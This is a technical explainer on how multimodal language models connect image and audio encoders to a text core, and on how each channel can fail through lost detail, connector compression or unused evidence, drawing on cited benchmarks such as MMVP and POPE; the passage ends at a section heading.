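# Reliability of multimodal models: how image and audio input can fail separately from the language model

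## How images and sound are connected to a language model

A multimodal model is a machine-learning system that accepts images or sound as well as text, and usually answers in text. Most developers build one around a language model already trained on text alone. This model, the language core, produces the answer. An encoder, a separate network, turns an image or a sound into a series of vectors (lists of numbers). A connector, often just a few layers, then converts those vectors into a form the language core accepts. Many papers call the connector a projector. An adapter consists of the encoder, the connector and any other weights a developer adds to the language core solely for one kind of input.

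These parts are trained in separate runs on different data, and some may be better than others. A model can solve a problem when a user types it and fail when the user sends the same problem as a photograph or voice message. Text, images and sound each have their own input channel (the path from the file to the answer), and each channel can fail while the others work. Finding where a failure happened usually means inspecting a model's internal vectors, which requires access to its weights. Researchers have therefore done much of this work on open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), and they know far less about how the largest commercial systems work internally.

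### One image, from file to answer

LLaVA-1.5, an open model from the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Microsoft Research, is a good first example because its design is very simple. It uses a two-layer connector to link CLIP, an image encoder that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions, to Vicuna, a language model of 7 or 13 billion parameters (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023, *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*).

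Software first converts every picture to 336 by 336 pixels. The encoder then cuts it into square patches. *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024) gives the encoder's full name as CLIP ViT-L/14@336px, where 14 is the side of a patch in pixels, so there are 336 / 14 = 24 patches along each edge and 24 × 24 = 576 in all. Each patch holds 14 × 14 pixels with three color values each, or 588 numbers. The encoder turns each patch into a vector, adds information about its position, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers in which each one takes in information from all the others. The output for each patch is a vector of 1,024 numbers that describes the patch in the context of the picture.

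The connector changes the width of these vectors but not their number. *X-LLaVA* (2024), which presents a later bilingual model, reports that the connector turns a block of 576 × 1,024 numbers into one of 576 × 5,120, where 5,120 is the width of a word vector in the 13-billion-parameter core. If both connector layers are that wide, they hold about 31 million weights, roughly 0.25% of the core.

Each of the 576 resulting vectors is an image token. It takes one place in the language core's input, as a word or word fragment does, but it corresponds to no entry in the vocabulary. The user's question follows, perhaps ten or twenty text tokens long. The core processes this sequence with attention, the operation by which one token draws information from others. In a language model, a token cannot draw information from tokens that come after it. Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) point out in *Visual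 Representations inside the Language Model* that when the image comes before the question, as it generally does, the question cannot change the vectors the core computes for the image. Those vectors are the same whether the user asks about a shirt or a street sign. The question's tokens therefore have to draw the relevant information from the image tokens, and the core then produces its answer one token at a time.

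Small print becomes hard to read when a page is reduced to 336 pixels, so Liu and colleagues also built a high-resolution variant of LLaVA-1.5. It splits the picture into as many as six tiles of 224 pixels, encodes each tile separately, joins the results into one large feature map and adds a shrunken copy of the whole picture. A 7-billion-parameter version scored 31.9 on MM-Vet, a test of mixed visual skills, with the tiles alone and 35.1 with the copy added, presumably because an encoder that processes one tile at a time has no information about the rest of the picture.

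### One recording, from file to answer

Speech is processed similarly, with one more conversion at the start. Many speech language models use the encoder from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognizer. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes how Whisper was trained on 680,000 hours of transcribed recordings. Whisper processes audio in 30-second windows, each containing 480,000 numbers at 16,000 samples per second. Software converts these numbers into a spectrogram, a table of the sound's energy in each of 80 frequency bands. Each measurement covers 25 milliseconds of sound, and a new one starts every 10 milliseconds, which gives 3,000 measurements, called frames. The encoder's second convolution layer, which combines neighboring frames, reduces these to 1,500 vectors, one for every 20 milliseconds. The encoder then adds information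 from the rest of the window to each vector. Whisper's decoder would turn these vectors into a transcript, but a speech language model drops that decoder and passes the vectors to its own connector.

At fifty vectors per second, a 30-minute recording produces 90,000 vectors, according to *Voxtral* (2025), Mistral AI's report on its two open speech models. Most designs shorten the sequence before it reaches the language core, but by different amounts. The figures below come from *Voxtral*, *Stride-k Subsampling* (2026), a paper on ways to cut audio tokens further, and Microsoft's *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025).

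| Model | How the sequence becomes shorter | Audio tokens per 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio, Audio Flamingo 3 | the average of each pair of neighboring vectors | 750 |
| Voxtral | a small network turns four vectors into one | 375 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | convolution layers in its own encoder cut the frame rate by eight | 375 |
| LLaMA-Omni2 | five vectors joined end to end, then projected | 300 |

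Representing audio with fewer tokens does not always make a model less accurate. Mistral's team trained versions of Voxtral at 50, 25, 12.5 and 6.25 tokens per second. Speech recognition was barely worse at rates down to 12.5, and the 12.5 version scored 1.5 points higher than the 50 version on a set of spoken questions. At 6.25, the error rate on French rose by more than a point. The team guesses that at 12.5 per second an audio token carries roughly as much information as a text token, which suits a language model trained on text.

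Voxtral's encoder processes audio in 30-second windows. Voxtral pads a three-second question to 30 seconds, because French speech recognition was slightly worse without the padding in tests. It cuts a longer recording into 30-second chunks, and the encoder processes each chunk separately. If a speaker's voice changes between minute one and minute five, only the language model can compare the two.

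### Ways of joining the parts

The original LLaVA, described in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), used a single matrix $W$ to turn the encoder's vectors $Z$ into image tokens $H = W \cdot Z$. LLaVA-1.5 replaced this matrix with a small two-layer projector. In Liu and colleagues' tests, that change modestly raised a 7-billion-parameter model's MM-Vet score, from 26.3 to 27.8. Projectors of this kind pass on one token for every image patch, without selecting among them.

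*BLIP-2* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023), from Salesforce Research, describes a connector that selects which image information reaches the language model. The connector is a network with 188 million parameters, placed between an encoder and a language model that are both frozen, meaning that training doesn't change their weights. It has 32 learned query vectors, each of which gathers information from the encoder's output through attention. Its output is always 32 vectors of 768 numbers, whatever the size of the image. The encoder supplied 257 vectors of 1,024 numbers, so the connector passes on less than a tenth as many numbers. Li and colleagues call this an "information bottleneck", and it is deliberate, since they trained the queries to keep what is most relevant to the accompanying text. The queries are therefore less likely to keep details that captions seldom mention, and they select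 before any question from a user comes in.

Flamingo, a DeepMind model, leaves the language core's input sequence to text. Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues (2022), in *Flamingo*, first reduced each image or video to 64 visual tokens and then inserted new cross-attention layers between the frozen layers of the language model. Through these layers text tokens draw on the visual ones. Each new layer has a gate. If $h$ is a text token's vector and $v$ the visual tokens, the layer computes

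$$h' = h + \tanh(\alpha) \cdot \mathrm{CrossAttention}(h, v)$$

and $\alpha$ starts at zero. At the beginning of training, then, the model gives exactly the output of the original language model, and visual information enters only as far as training opens the gates.

To build Phi-4-Multimodal, Microsoft's team froze Phi-4-Mini, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters, and trained two sets of additional weights, one for vision (370 million) and one for speech (460 million). Both use LoRA, a method that adds the product of two thin matrices to an existing weight matrix, so that the model uses $W + BA$ in place of $W$ without changing $W$ itself. Images activate the vision weights, audio activates the speech weights, and text alone runs through the original model. The *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* explains this design by saying that fine-tuning the base language model for other inputs often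 weakens its language skills. It also says that the Flamingo approach, which Meta's Llama vision models also follow, scores lower on visual benchmarks than full fine-tuning.

Other developers train one network on all kinds of input from the start. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) reserves the word "native" for such designs and treats early fusion as their highest form, in which every input becomes tokens and one transformer (the layered attention network behind current language models) handles them all. *From Pixels to Words* (2026) traces a line of models that feed image patches directly into the language model without a separate encoder, from Fuyu and EVE to NEO, and presents a new one, NEO-ov. It reports that NEO came much closer to good three-part models, though this claim comes from people who build such systems. A controlled comparison in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*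 (2026) gives a reason for doubt. Models with an image encoder trained from scratch and models with no encoder reached the same loss (average prediction error) on held-out text, 2.003. But the other held-out loss in the comparison was higher without the encoder, 1.061 against 0.960, and most scores on visual questions were lower. Two models can therefore perform equally well on text but differ on images, even when neither uses a pretrained encoder.

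The three-part arrangement is still usual in open models from 2025 and 2026 whose designs are published. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a SigLIP-2 encoder (a newer encoder that serves the same purpose as CLIP), a two-layer connector that merges each 2 × 2 block of encoder vectors into one token, and language models with 2 billion to 235 billion parameters. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the same three components for audio models. It also describes an alternative that converts sound into discrete codes, which risks losing acoustic cues.

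Qwen3-VL adds a refinement called DeepStack, which feeds vectors from several depths of the encoder into several layers of the language model, instead of feeding them all in at the input. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that the name covers different methods. The original DeepStack started with a 576-token view of the image and added close-up crops at later layers, which increased both the number of tokens and the resolution. Qwen3-VL and Granite add further versions of the same grid, without any finer view of the image.

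Developers of closed models generally do not publish the encoder, the connector or the order of training, and customers receive the model's answers but not its internal vectors. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a current frontier model has a separate encoder at all. In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, Billa (2026) examined the internal vectors of two open speech models, Qwen2-Audio and Ultravox, but could judge Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash only by its answers.

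### The order of training

Developers usually train the encoder first. CLIP learned from captioned images and Whisper from transcribed recordings, both without the language model that would later use their output. The language model learns separately from text. Developers then train the connector and finally tune the parts together.

LLaVA follows this order closely. *Large Multimodal Models* (2023), a set of tutorial notes, describes two stages. The first updates only the projection and trains it only on image captioning, and the second updates the projection and the language model together. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) adds that the CLIP encoder stays frozen. For LLaVA-1.5, Liu and colleagues used 558,000 image-caption pairs in the first stage and 665,000 instruction-answer examples in the second. Both stages together took about a day on eight graphics processors.

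Phi-4-Multimodal's speech channel shows what each step contributes. Microsoft's team took an encoder from an existing speech recognizer and trained it, together with the connector, on about two million hours of transcribed speech while the language core stayed frozen. After this stage, the model could only transcribe recordings. The team then froze the encoder and trained the connector and the speech LoRA on some 100 million examples of varied tasks, after which the model could also summarize recordings and answer questions about them. Some developers follow this order less strictly. According to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL's encoder trains alone first, then all three parts train together, and a last stage extends the model to long videos.

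This history largely explains how a channel can be weak while text ability stays intact. Typed questions don't pass through the image or audio encoder, so text benchmarks can't reveal a fault in either. Developers also protect text ability. Some freeze the language model, and others mix text into the later stages of training, as Mistral did for Voxtral. The larger version of Voxtral performs about as well on text benchmarks as the text-only Mistral Small 3.1. Image and audio input have no comparable safeguard, because there is no earlier, better version of them to preserve.

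The image and audio parts also learn from less data and less direct feedback. Phi-4-Mini trained on 5 trillion tokens of text, and the visual pretraining that followed used half a trillion tokens of images and text combined. During that pretraining, the model was corrected only on the words it predicted, not on the image tokens. If a caption does not mention the number on a bus, nothing in that example trains the encoder or the connector to preserve it. The visual parts also learn little from words that the core can predict from the preceding words. Late in Voxtral's training, Mistral ranked alternative answers with a reward model that received a transcript instead of the recording, so tone of voice could affect the ranking only where it could be inferred from the transcript.

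Experiments that keep the starting language core the same show how much performance depends on the adapter. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) includes two models with the same core and the same type of encoder, one at 256 pixels and the other at 384. Both score 66.80 on a science quiz, but on questions about documents they score 15.92 and 24.62 respectively. For sound, *Qwen-MusicAVQA-7B* (2026) compares two encoders that both supply 32 tokens to the same core. With an encoder that first compresses the whole clip into a single vector, the model answered 69.9% of questions about musical performances correctly. With Whisper, which keeps a sequence of moments, it answered 95.9% correctly. These are single training runs, and the connectors differ greatly in size (the weaker model has the larger one), so the exact gap is unreliable. However,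 a 26-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and the language core cannot explain it.

### Instruments for looking inside

Researchers have several methods for telling what a channel delivers and what the core does with it. The simplest uses the model's ordinary output. Before each token of the answer, a language model computes a score for every entry in its vocabulary (200,064 of them in Phi-4-Multimodal) and converts the scores into probabilities. These probabilities form the next-token distribution, $p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$, where $y_t$ is the next token, $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far and $x$ is the input. The distribution contains information that the answer alone does not. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.62 with the right picture and 0.60 with a blank one. It answers "yes" both times, but comparing the probabilities shows that the picture made almost no difference.

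A linear probe tests whether a particular fact is available in a vector. The researcher collects internal vectors $h$ for many inputs whose true labels are known, fits a simple formula $\hat{y} = Wh + b$ that predicts the label, and checks it on inputs not used in the fitting. Billa applied linear probes at nine depths of the language core, with 1,000 utterances, to find where pitch, loudness and the spoken letters were recoverable. The formula is kept simple because a powerful classifier might work out the answer itself from raw material that the model never processed. A successful probe shows that the information is present in an accessible form, but not that the model uses it when it answers.

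The logit lens is a way to interpret intermediate vectors as words. A language model normally applies its unembedding matrix $W_U$, which turns a vector into vocabulary scores, only to the vectors of the last layer. The logit lens applies it to a vector from an earlier layer $\ell$, $\mathrm{softmax}(W_U \cdot \mathrm{norm}(h_\ell))$, and lists the most probable tokens. Billa used it at the positions of Ultravox's audio tokens. If the top tokens match the words of the recording, the model has in effect transcribed the recording internally. Information that no single word expresses, such as the exact position of an object, can be present in the vector but missing from the list.

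Ablation means removing an input or part of a model and observing what changes. For example, a tester might replace a picture with a gray square. Billa used a more refined form, which computes which directions in the vectors allow a linear prediction of the spoken text and deletes only those. He deleted them at all nine depths at once so that the model could not recover the information from a layer he had left alone. Because deleting anything from a network may damage it, he also removed a random set of directions equal in size to one of the text sets. A drop in accuracy means little without such a control, since general damage could also cause it. Ablation with a control provides evidence that the model depends on the information, which a probe cannot provide.

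### Where an error can arise

Suppose a user uploads a scanned page with a bar chart of quarterly sales. The values 31, 38, 47 and 41 are printed above the bars, and the user asks how much sales rose from the second quarter to the third. The right answer is 9, but the model answers 3. The error could have occurred in at least five places.

1. File processing. The scan is 1,680 pixels wide and the software reduces it to 336. Digits that were 20 pixels tall are now 4 pixels tall, less than a third of a patch, and the 7 in "47" has become indistinguishable from a 1. The model subtracts 38 from 41.
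2. The encoder. The digits arrive in legible form, but the encoder produces nearly the same vector for a patch with "47" as for a patch with "41".
3. The connector. The encoder's vectors do differ, and the difference disappears when the connector merges four of them into one token or squeezes the page into 32 queries.
4. The language core's use of the tokens. A probe could recover 47 from the image tokens, yet the core draws on the tokens of the neighboring bar and works with 41.
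5. The core's reasoning. The core has all four numbers right and subtracts the wrong pair, the second quarter from the fourth. It would make the same mistake if the user had typed the numbers in.

Each of these paths leads to the same answer, 3, and a fluent explanation such as "sales rose from 38 to 41" would fit the first four equally well. They need different remedies, however. A sharper scan or a crop helps with lost pixels but does not fix a wrong subtraction, and a stronger language model may fix the subtraction but would not change the encoder. Researchers call it a representation failure when the evidence is missing from the model's internal vectors, and a utilization failure when the evidence is present but the answer is still wrong.

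In one test on speech, errors that looked like mishearing were mostly errors in interpreting the words. Billa had Ultravox sort spoken news items by topic, then had Whisper transcribe the same recordings and a text-only copy of Ultravox's language model sort the transcripts. When both systems were wrong, they nearly always chose the same wrong topic, and in 81% of those shared errors the transcript was correct. For example, an item about iTunes selling a charity single was sorted under business instead of technology, even though every word was transcribed correctly.

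## Detail lost in the encoder or the connector

Some errors arise before the input reaches the language core, unlike most of those in Billa's speech test. Suppose two photographs show the same dog, facing left in one and right in the other, and the connector outputs the same image tokens for both. The language core receives identical input, so it gives the same answer about which way the dog is facing and is wrong about at least one photograph, however well it reasons. This is a pure representation failure, because the tokens contain none of the evidence needed to answer correctly.

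Two different pictures almost never produce exactly the same tokens, but the difference may be too faint for the language model to use, even if a classifier trained to detect it could do so. Whether a detail is "missing" is therefore partly a matter of degree, and people who disagree about how much an encoder loses often disagree about what counts as missing.

### Why detail disappears

The simplest cause is low resolution. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) lists it among the main weaknesses of encoders derived from CLIP, and the original LLaVA worked at only 224 by 224 pixels. Even at LLaVA-1.5's higher resolution, a license plate that is 120 pixels wide in a 4,000-pixel photograph shrinks to 10 pixels, which is less than one patch, so no later stage of the model can distinguish an 8 from a B.

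The training objective matters too. CLIP learned to pick the right caption for a picture out of a batch of captions. If $I$ is the image vector, $T^+$ the vector of the right caption and $\beta$ a scaling constant, the loss is

$$L = -\log \frac{\exp(I \cdot T^+/\beta)}{\sum_{T} \exp(I \cdot T/\beta)}$$

where the sum runs over all captions in the batch. The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the right caption. At a probability of 0.99 the loss is about 0.01, and training has almost nothing left to correct. If the other captions describe kitchens and football matches, an encoder can get there for "a dog on a beach" without recording which way the dog faces or how many gulls stand behind it. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis for Visual Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, make the same point: web captions are short and noisy,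 and the wrong captions usually differ a lot from the right one. (An audio encoder trained on transcripts has a similar incentive to neglect tone of voice.)

Encoders lose different details depending on how they were trained. *Diving into Mitigating Hallucinations from a Vision Perspective for Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes CLIP as weaker on fine detail than DINOv2, an encoder that Meta trained on images without text. It also reports that the choice of encoder changes which kinds of false description a model produces.

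Connectors can remove more detail. Idefics2, an open model with 8 billion parameters, turns 576 patch vectors into 64 tokens, so each token covers nine patches on average. Most encoders and connectors process the image without using the user's question, so they can't give more capacity to a license plate when the question is about it.

### Image pairs that CLIP barely separates

Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Wide Shut?*, searched for such losses automatically. They encoded pictures from two large collections with both CLIP and DINOv2 and looked for pairs whose cosine similarity was above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. They inspected the pairs by eye, found a visible difference in each pair and wrote a simple question about it, such as whether a dog faces left or right.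 The test, MMVP, has 150 pairs and 300 questions. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both pictures, so random guessing between two options earns 25%.

People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. Among early 2024 models, only GPT-4V and Gemini scored above chance on pairs, and GPT-4V was still more than 50 points below people. LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP scored below chance.

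Tong and colleagues sorted the questions into nine visual patterns, including orientation, counting, viewpoint and printed text, and tested whether bigger CLIP-type encoders could match pictures to short descriptions of each pattern. Size and training data clearly helped with only two patterns, "color and appearance" and "state and condition". The original CLIP averaged 19.3%, an encoder with about 5 billion parameters averaged 33.3%, and the best encoder reached 39.3%. Each pattern had 15 pairs, so one pair changes a score by almost 7 points and the differences between individual patterns are rough. LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP tended to do badly on the same patterns as CLIP, with a correlation above 0.7, though that figure is based on only nine data points.

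MMVP may not directly measure what encoders lose. Tong and colleagues chose the pairs because CLIP rated them as similar, so a model built on CLIP starts at a disadvantage that a model with another encoder may not share. CLIP's similarity score also compares one summary vector per picture, while LLaVA-1.5's language model receives 576 patch vectors per picture, which may differ between two pictures even when their summary vectors nearly match. The summary vectors also differ slightly, since a similarity of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of about 18 degrees.

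Researchers still use the test. *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* (2026) includes it in an evaluation of Qwen3-VL models with up to 235 billion parameters. *Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary* (2026) gives scores for smaller open models:

| Model | Questions correct | Pairs correct |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 25% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 52.3% | 20.7% |
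| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 70.3% | 47.3% |
| VL-Rethinker, a reasoning-trained relative of Qwen2.5-VL | 74.3% | 52.0% |

Together, the two columns imply that Qwen2.5-VL-7B got exactly one of the two questions right in 46% of pairs, as happens when a model gives the same answer for both pictures. It got both wrong in fewer than 7%.

Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's chance-level score on MMVP is strange because the model scores 78.5% on V*, a test of details in high-resolution photographs, nearly as much as Qwen2.5-VL-7B with 79.6%. Test software that misread or truncated the model's long reasoning would produce the same pattern, so the MMVP score is weak evidence about its encoder. The MMVP questions have also been public since January 2024, and some models may have been trained on them.

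No comparable MMVP scores seem to exist for current GPT, Gemini or Claude models. The nearest substitute is *What Makes LVLMs Hallucinate Less?* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which pairs photographs with edited copies and asks a yes-or-no question whose right answer changes between the two. On the pairs that test whether a model confuses similar-looking things, LLaVA-1.5 got 36% right, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 63%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 72%, GPT-5 76% and GLM-4.5 89%. Models have improved a great deal, but GPT-5 still failed on about a quarter of the pairs. Outsiders can't tell whether its encoder or its language core caused these failures.

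### What a connector changes

Tong and colleagues examined encoders. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Embeddings*, looked at the next step with a measure of how much the connector rearranges pictures relative to each other. For each picture, they find the $k$ pictures with the most similar vectors before the connector and again after it, and count how many appear in both lists:

$$R(x,k) = \frac{|N_{\text{before}}(x,k) \cap N_{\text{after}}(x,k)|}{k}$$

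For example, with $k = 3$, the nearest neighbors of a photograph of a robin might be pictures of two other robins and a sparrow before the connector, and pictures of one of those robins, the sparrow and a finch after it. Two of the three neighbors are the same, so the overlap is 2/3. The researchers average this overlap over all pictures in a collection.

Li and colleagues tested three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. LLaVA, whose connector keeps one token per patch, had the highest overlap, at no more than 61.6%. To test whether the rearrangement does harm, they used photographs of 200 bird species and checked how often the five nearest neighbors included a bird of the same species.

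| Model | Connector | Vectors before and after | Neighbor overlap | Same species found, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | two-layer network, patch by patch | 576, 576 | 40% | 21.8%, 17.2% |
| Idefics2 | attention with a fixed number of outputs | 576, 64 | 39% | 30.8%, 25.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | merges four neighboring patches | 576, 144 | 8% | 11.7%, 26.4% |

A changed neighborhood does not necessarily mean lost information. Qwen2.5-VL's neighborhoods changed the most, yet its vectors were more than twice as good at finding the right species after the connector as before it. Li and colleagues suspect this is because the Qwen team kept training the encoder together with the rest of the model, so the vectors between the encoder and the connector no longer had to be useful by themselves.

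A picture's nearest neighbor can change without any loss of information. Suppose three pictures are at the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), so the second is nearest to the first. A connector that multiplies the first coordinate by 10 moves the second picture to (10, 0), which makes the third nearest, but dividing that coordinate by 10 recovers everything. Li and colleagues note that "information loss" in their sense may be a change in geometry. The measure can also miss a real loss. If a connector erased the one faint component that distinguishes a 7 from a 1, two scanned pages could keep exactly the same neighbors.

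Jing and colleagues tested the connector of LLaVA-13B more directly, with linear probes on its input and output. On ImageNet, a set of photographs sorted into object categories, probe accuracy fell from 71.97% before the connector to 70.83% after it, and on two easier sets it fell by less than a percentage point. Most information about what kind of object a picture shows therefore passes through this connector, even though connectors of the same design considerably change which images are represented near one another. Probes for broad categories give little evidence about whether the connector preserves position, count or small print.

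Li and colleagues also tried to reconstruct each patch vector from the connector's output. In one example, LLaVA was given a user's photograph containing a row of digits and asked "What is the fifth number?" It answered "18". The fifth number was 8, and the patches showing it were among the ten that the reconstruction network recovered worst. LLaVA and Idefics2 were less accurate when patches relevant to the answer were hard to reconstruct, but Qwen2.5-VL showed no clear relationship. Poor reconstruction can also result from the reconstruction network itself. When the researchers replaced a simple network with a transformer on the same LLaVA vectors, the average error rose from about 0.05 to 0.24. Comparing patches within one model, using the same reconstruction network, is therefore more reliable than comparing models.

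### The Turing Eye Test

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw a much broader conclusion from failures of this kind. They built the Turing Eye Test from 490 images in four groups: words that appear only when the viewer looks at the whole picture and ignores the small scenes within it, distorted characters on curved surfaces, dot patterns like those in color blindness tests, and glyphs that fuse several Chinese characters. They tested fifteen models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. On the first attempt, almost all scored 0 on every group, and the best single result was 2.5%. Scores barely improved with 32 attempts or with three worked examples in the prompt, although the examples raised Gemini's score on the Chinese glyphs from 2.5% to 7.5%. All fifteen models date from 2025 or earlier, so these scores do not describe current frontier models.

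Gao and colleagues then retrained different parts of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the tasks and measured accuracy at the first attempt:

| Part retrained | Hidden words | Distorted characters | Color dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Language core | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Connector | 0% | 0% | 1.3% |
| Encoder | 86.7% | 94.0% | 87.3% |

This is good evidence that, in this model, the encoder was where these tasks failed. The paper's theoretical claim goes further. The language core works from the tokens $g(f(x))$, where $f$ is the encoder and $g$ the connector. More reasoning changes what the core does with the tokens, but it can't restore a difference that the tokens lack. Gao and colleagues express this as a bound on the error in the answer,

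$$\|\hat{y} - y\| \le L \cdot (\varepsilon_{\text{enc}} + \varepsilon_{\text{proj}})$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{enc}}$ is the distance between the encoder's output and an ideal one for the task, $\varepsilon_{\text{proj}}$ is the part of that output that no method could reconstruct from the tokens, and $L$ is a constant for the task. They conclude that models should reason while they process the picture, before converting it into tokens suited to a language model.

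The bound alone doesn't show that the architecture makes errors unavoidable. It limits how large the error can be, and a model may do much better than the limit. To prove a minimum error, Gao and colleagues would need pictures with different answers to end up with the same tokens. They assume only that connectors place such pictures close together, and a language core can sometimes separate vectors that are close. The retraining results also fit awkwardly with a claim about the architecture. When only the encoder changed, the old connector passed on enough detail, and the old language core used it well enough, for accuracy of about 87% to 94%, even though the model still encoded first and reasoned afterward.

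Gao and colleagues reply that the gains did not carry over to tasks with a different visual style, so the retrained encoder had probably memorized patterns specific to these images. This is a fair reason to doubt that retraining on a few puzzles fixes the problem, but it doesn't show what broader training of the encoder would achieve.

### Zooming, cropping and looking again

The language core can't recover lost detail from the tokens it already has, but a model that can go back to the original pixels can encode them again. In the example of the license plate that shrank to 10 pixels, if the first view shows a car in the lower left corner, a model with a cropping tool can cut out a region 400 pixels wide around the car and encode it at 336 pixels. The plate is then about 100 pixels wide and spans seven patches. The new tokens contain detail that the model could not have computed from the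 old ones, however long it reasoned. The model chooses this crop based on the question, while LLaVA-1.5's high-resolution variant is cruder and cuts every picture into tiles, whatever the question.

When Gao and colleagues reduced the resolution of their hidden-word images, accuracy went up. The small scenes in these images distract from the large letters, so shrinking the image helps, whereas zooming in would make things worse. Even on this test, then, a model that could look again at several sizes might succeed with some images that it fails on at full size.

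Gao and colleagues discuss image tools such as cropping and zooming, which OpenAI's o3 and several open models use, and reject them as a solution. They object that the decisive reasoning still happens in text and that the language core receives only the tools' results. In the main text, they give conceptual arguments for this but report no test of a model that crops or zooms in on their images. Running the same model with and without such tools would show how much of the failure comes from the first encoding.

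Zooming in on an image has limits. A crop helps only if something in the first view points to the right region, and it removes the surroundings, which is a problem for questions such as whether two long lines cross. A larger picture is also of little use when nothing in the encoder's training rewarded recording the property in question. Tong and colleagues compared low- and high-resolution versions of the same encoders on their nine patterns. CLIP went from 19.3% to 20.0%, while two other encoders got worse, one from 37.8% to 37.0% and the other from 39.3% to 34.8%. Zooming therefore helps with small print and distant objects but does little for the errors MMVP was designed to expose, such as confusing left and right.

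### Do encoders cause invented objects?

Models sometimes describe things that are not in the picture, an error called object hallucination. Researchers disagree about whether the encoder is responsible. Much of the evidence comes from POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether a certain object is present. In its hardest version, the absent objects are ones that often appear alongside those in the picture, such as a fork when the picture shows a plate.

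Jing and colleagues tested the parts of LLaVA-1.5 separately. Given a written list of the objects in each picture instead of the picture, the language core answered between 99% and 100% of POPE questions correctly. With the picture, the 7-billion-parameter model answered 85% to 87% correctly. When CLIP had to choose between a sentence naming an object in the picture and one naming an absent object, it was right 83% to 87% of the time. Jing and colleagues concluded that the language core is reliable when it gets correct information and that the encoder is one source of the errors. They also attributed poor alignment to the connector, because the average similarity between its output and the vectors of matching captions was only 0.03 to 0.06.

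The comparison with written lists is less informative than it looks, because a model can answer whether there is a dog by doing little more than finding the word "dog" in the list. On questions about relations between objects, the 7-billion-parameter core was less accurate with the written description (63%) than the whole model was with the picture (68%). The low similarity to captions is also hard to interpret, since image tokens can be usable without resembling a caption's words.

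CLIP's score may also reflect mistakes by its text encoder, which it uses to match pictures with sentences and which LLaVA does not contain. The 13-billion-parameter LLaVA, which relies on CLIP's image encoder, scored 91% on the easiest version of POPE, where CLIP scored 83%. On the hardest version, LLaVA fell to 84%, slightly below CLIP's 86%. The two tests differ in format, but the language core's expectations about which objects go together could plausibly explain this pattern, by helping LLaVA reject absent objects that would be out of place and misleading it about those that would fit the scene.

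Oh and Hwang (2026), in *Do Vision Encoders Truly Explain Object Hallucination?*, test CLIP's scoring method on OHD-Caps, a task in which CLIP must pick the one caption without invented objects. CLIP normally scores a caption as a whole, but Oh and Hwang average that score with a separate score for each noun. For example, if a true caption scores 0.28 and a version with an added chair scores 0.29, CLIP prefers the false one. If the true caption's three nouns score 0.22, 0.21 and 0.23, its new average is 0.235. The false caption has the same nouns plus "chair" at 0.12, so its average is 0.214 and CLIP now prefers the true caption.

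In an earlier version of the paper, *Vision-Encoders (Already) Know What They See* (2025), the change raised accuracy from 22.6% to 62.2% without any training on pictures from COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. The image vectors were the same, so much of the failure lay in how CLIP compared them with text. But retraining CLIP on the task brought accuracy to 84%, so the encoder may also have a real weakness. The 2025 version claimed that the encoder's capacity is "already enough" for detecting invented objects. The 2026 version, in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, says only that capacity is "not necessarily a major limiting factor" and restricts this claim to choosing among captions, not writing them.

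Their attempt to extend the result to a full model is less convincing. They used the new score to select training data for a LLaVA-style model, trying five levels of selection. At one level, POPE accuracy rose from 50.6% to 55.5%, where random guessing would get about 50%. The other four levels gave between 50.1% and 51.8%, so the one good result may well be chance.

*NoLan* (2026) checks the image encoder more directly by testing it alone on the pictures from POPE questions where LLaVA-1.5 invented an object. The encoder could still predict with high accuracy whether the object was there. *NoLan* instead attributes the errors to the language prior, meaning what the language model would answer from the wording of the question and general knowledge alone.

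In older LLaVA models, a better encoder seems to help mainly with telling similar things apart and to do little to stop the model from naming a common object it expects, such as a fork beside a plate. When Jing and colleagues retrained CLIP on finer distinctions and rebuilt LLaVA around it, POPE accuracy rose by less than a point, while accuracy on questions about attributes such as color rose by three. A study by He and colleagues compared LLaVA models that used 224-pixel and 336-pixel versions of CLIP. The 336-pixel version added about three points on pairs that test similar-looking things and one to two points on pairs that test objects a model expects from the context. The difference between the two kinds of pairs is tentative, because three points are only about five pairs in their test.

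## Visual evidence that is encoded but not used

The invented objects that *NoLan* attributed to the language prior are utilization failures, because the encoder had usually recorded the visual evidence but the answer was still wrong. This is hard to prove for a particular error, since the answer alone doesn't show whether the evidence was missing or unused. Most support for the existence of such failures therefore comes from probes, and its strength depends largely on how far a successful probe can be trusted.

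### Overlapping circles and crossing lines

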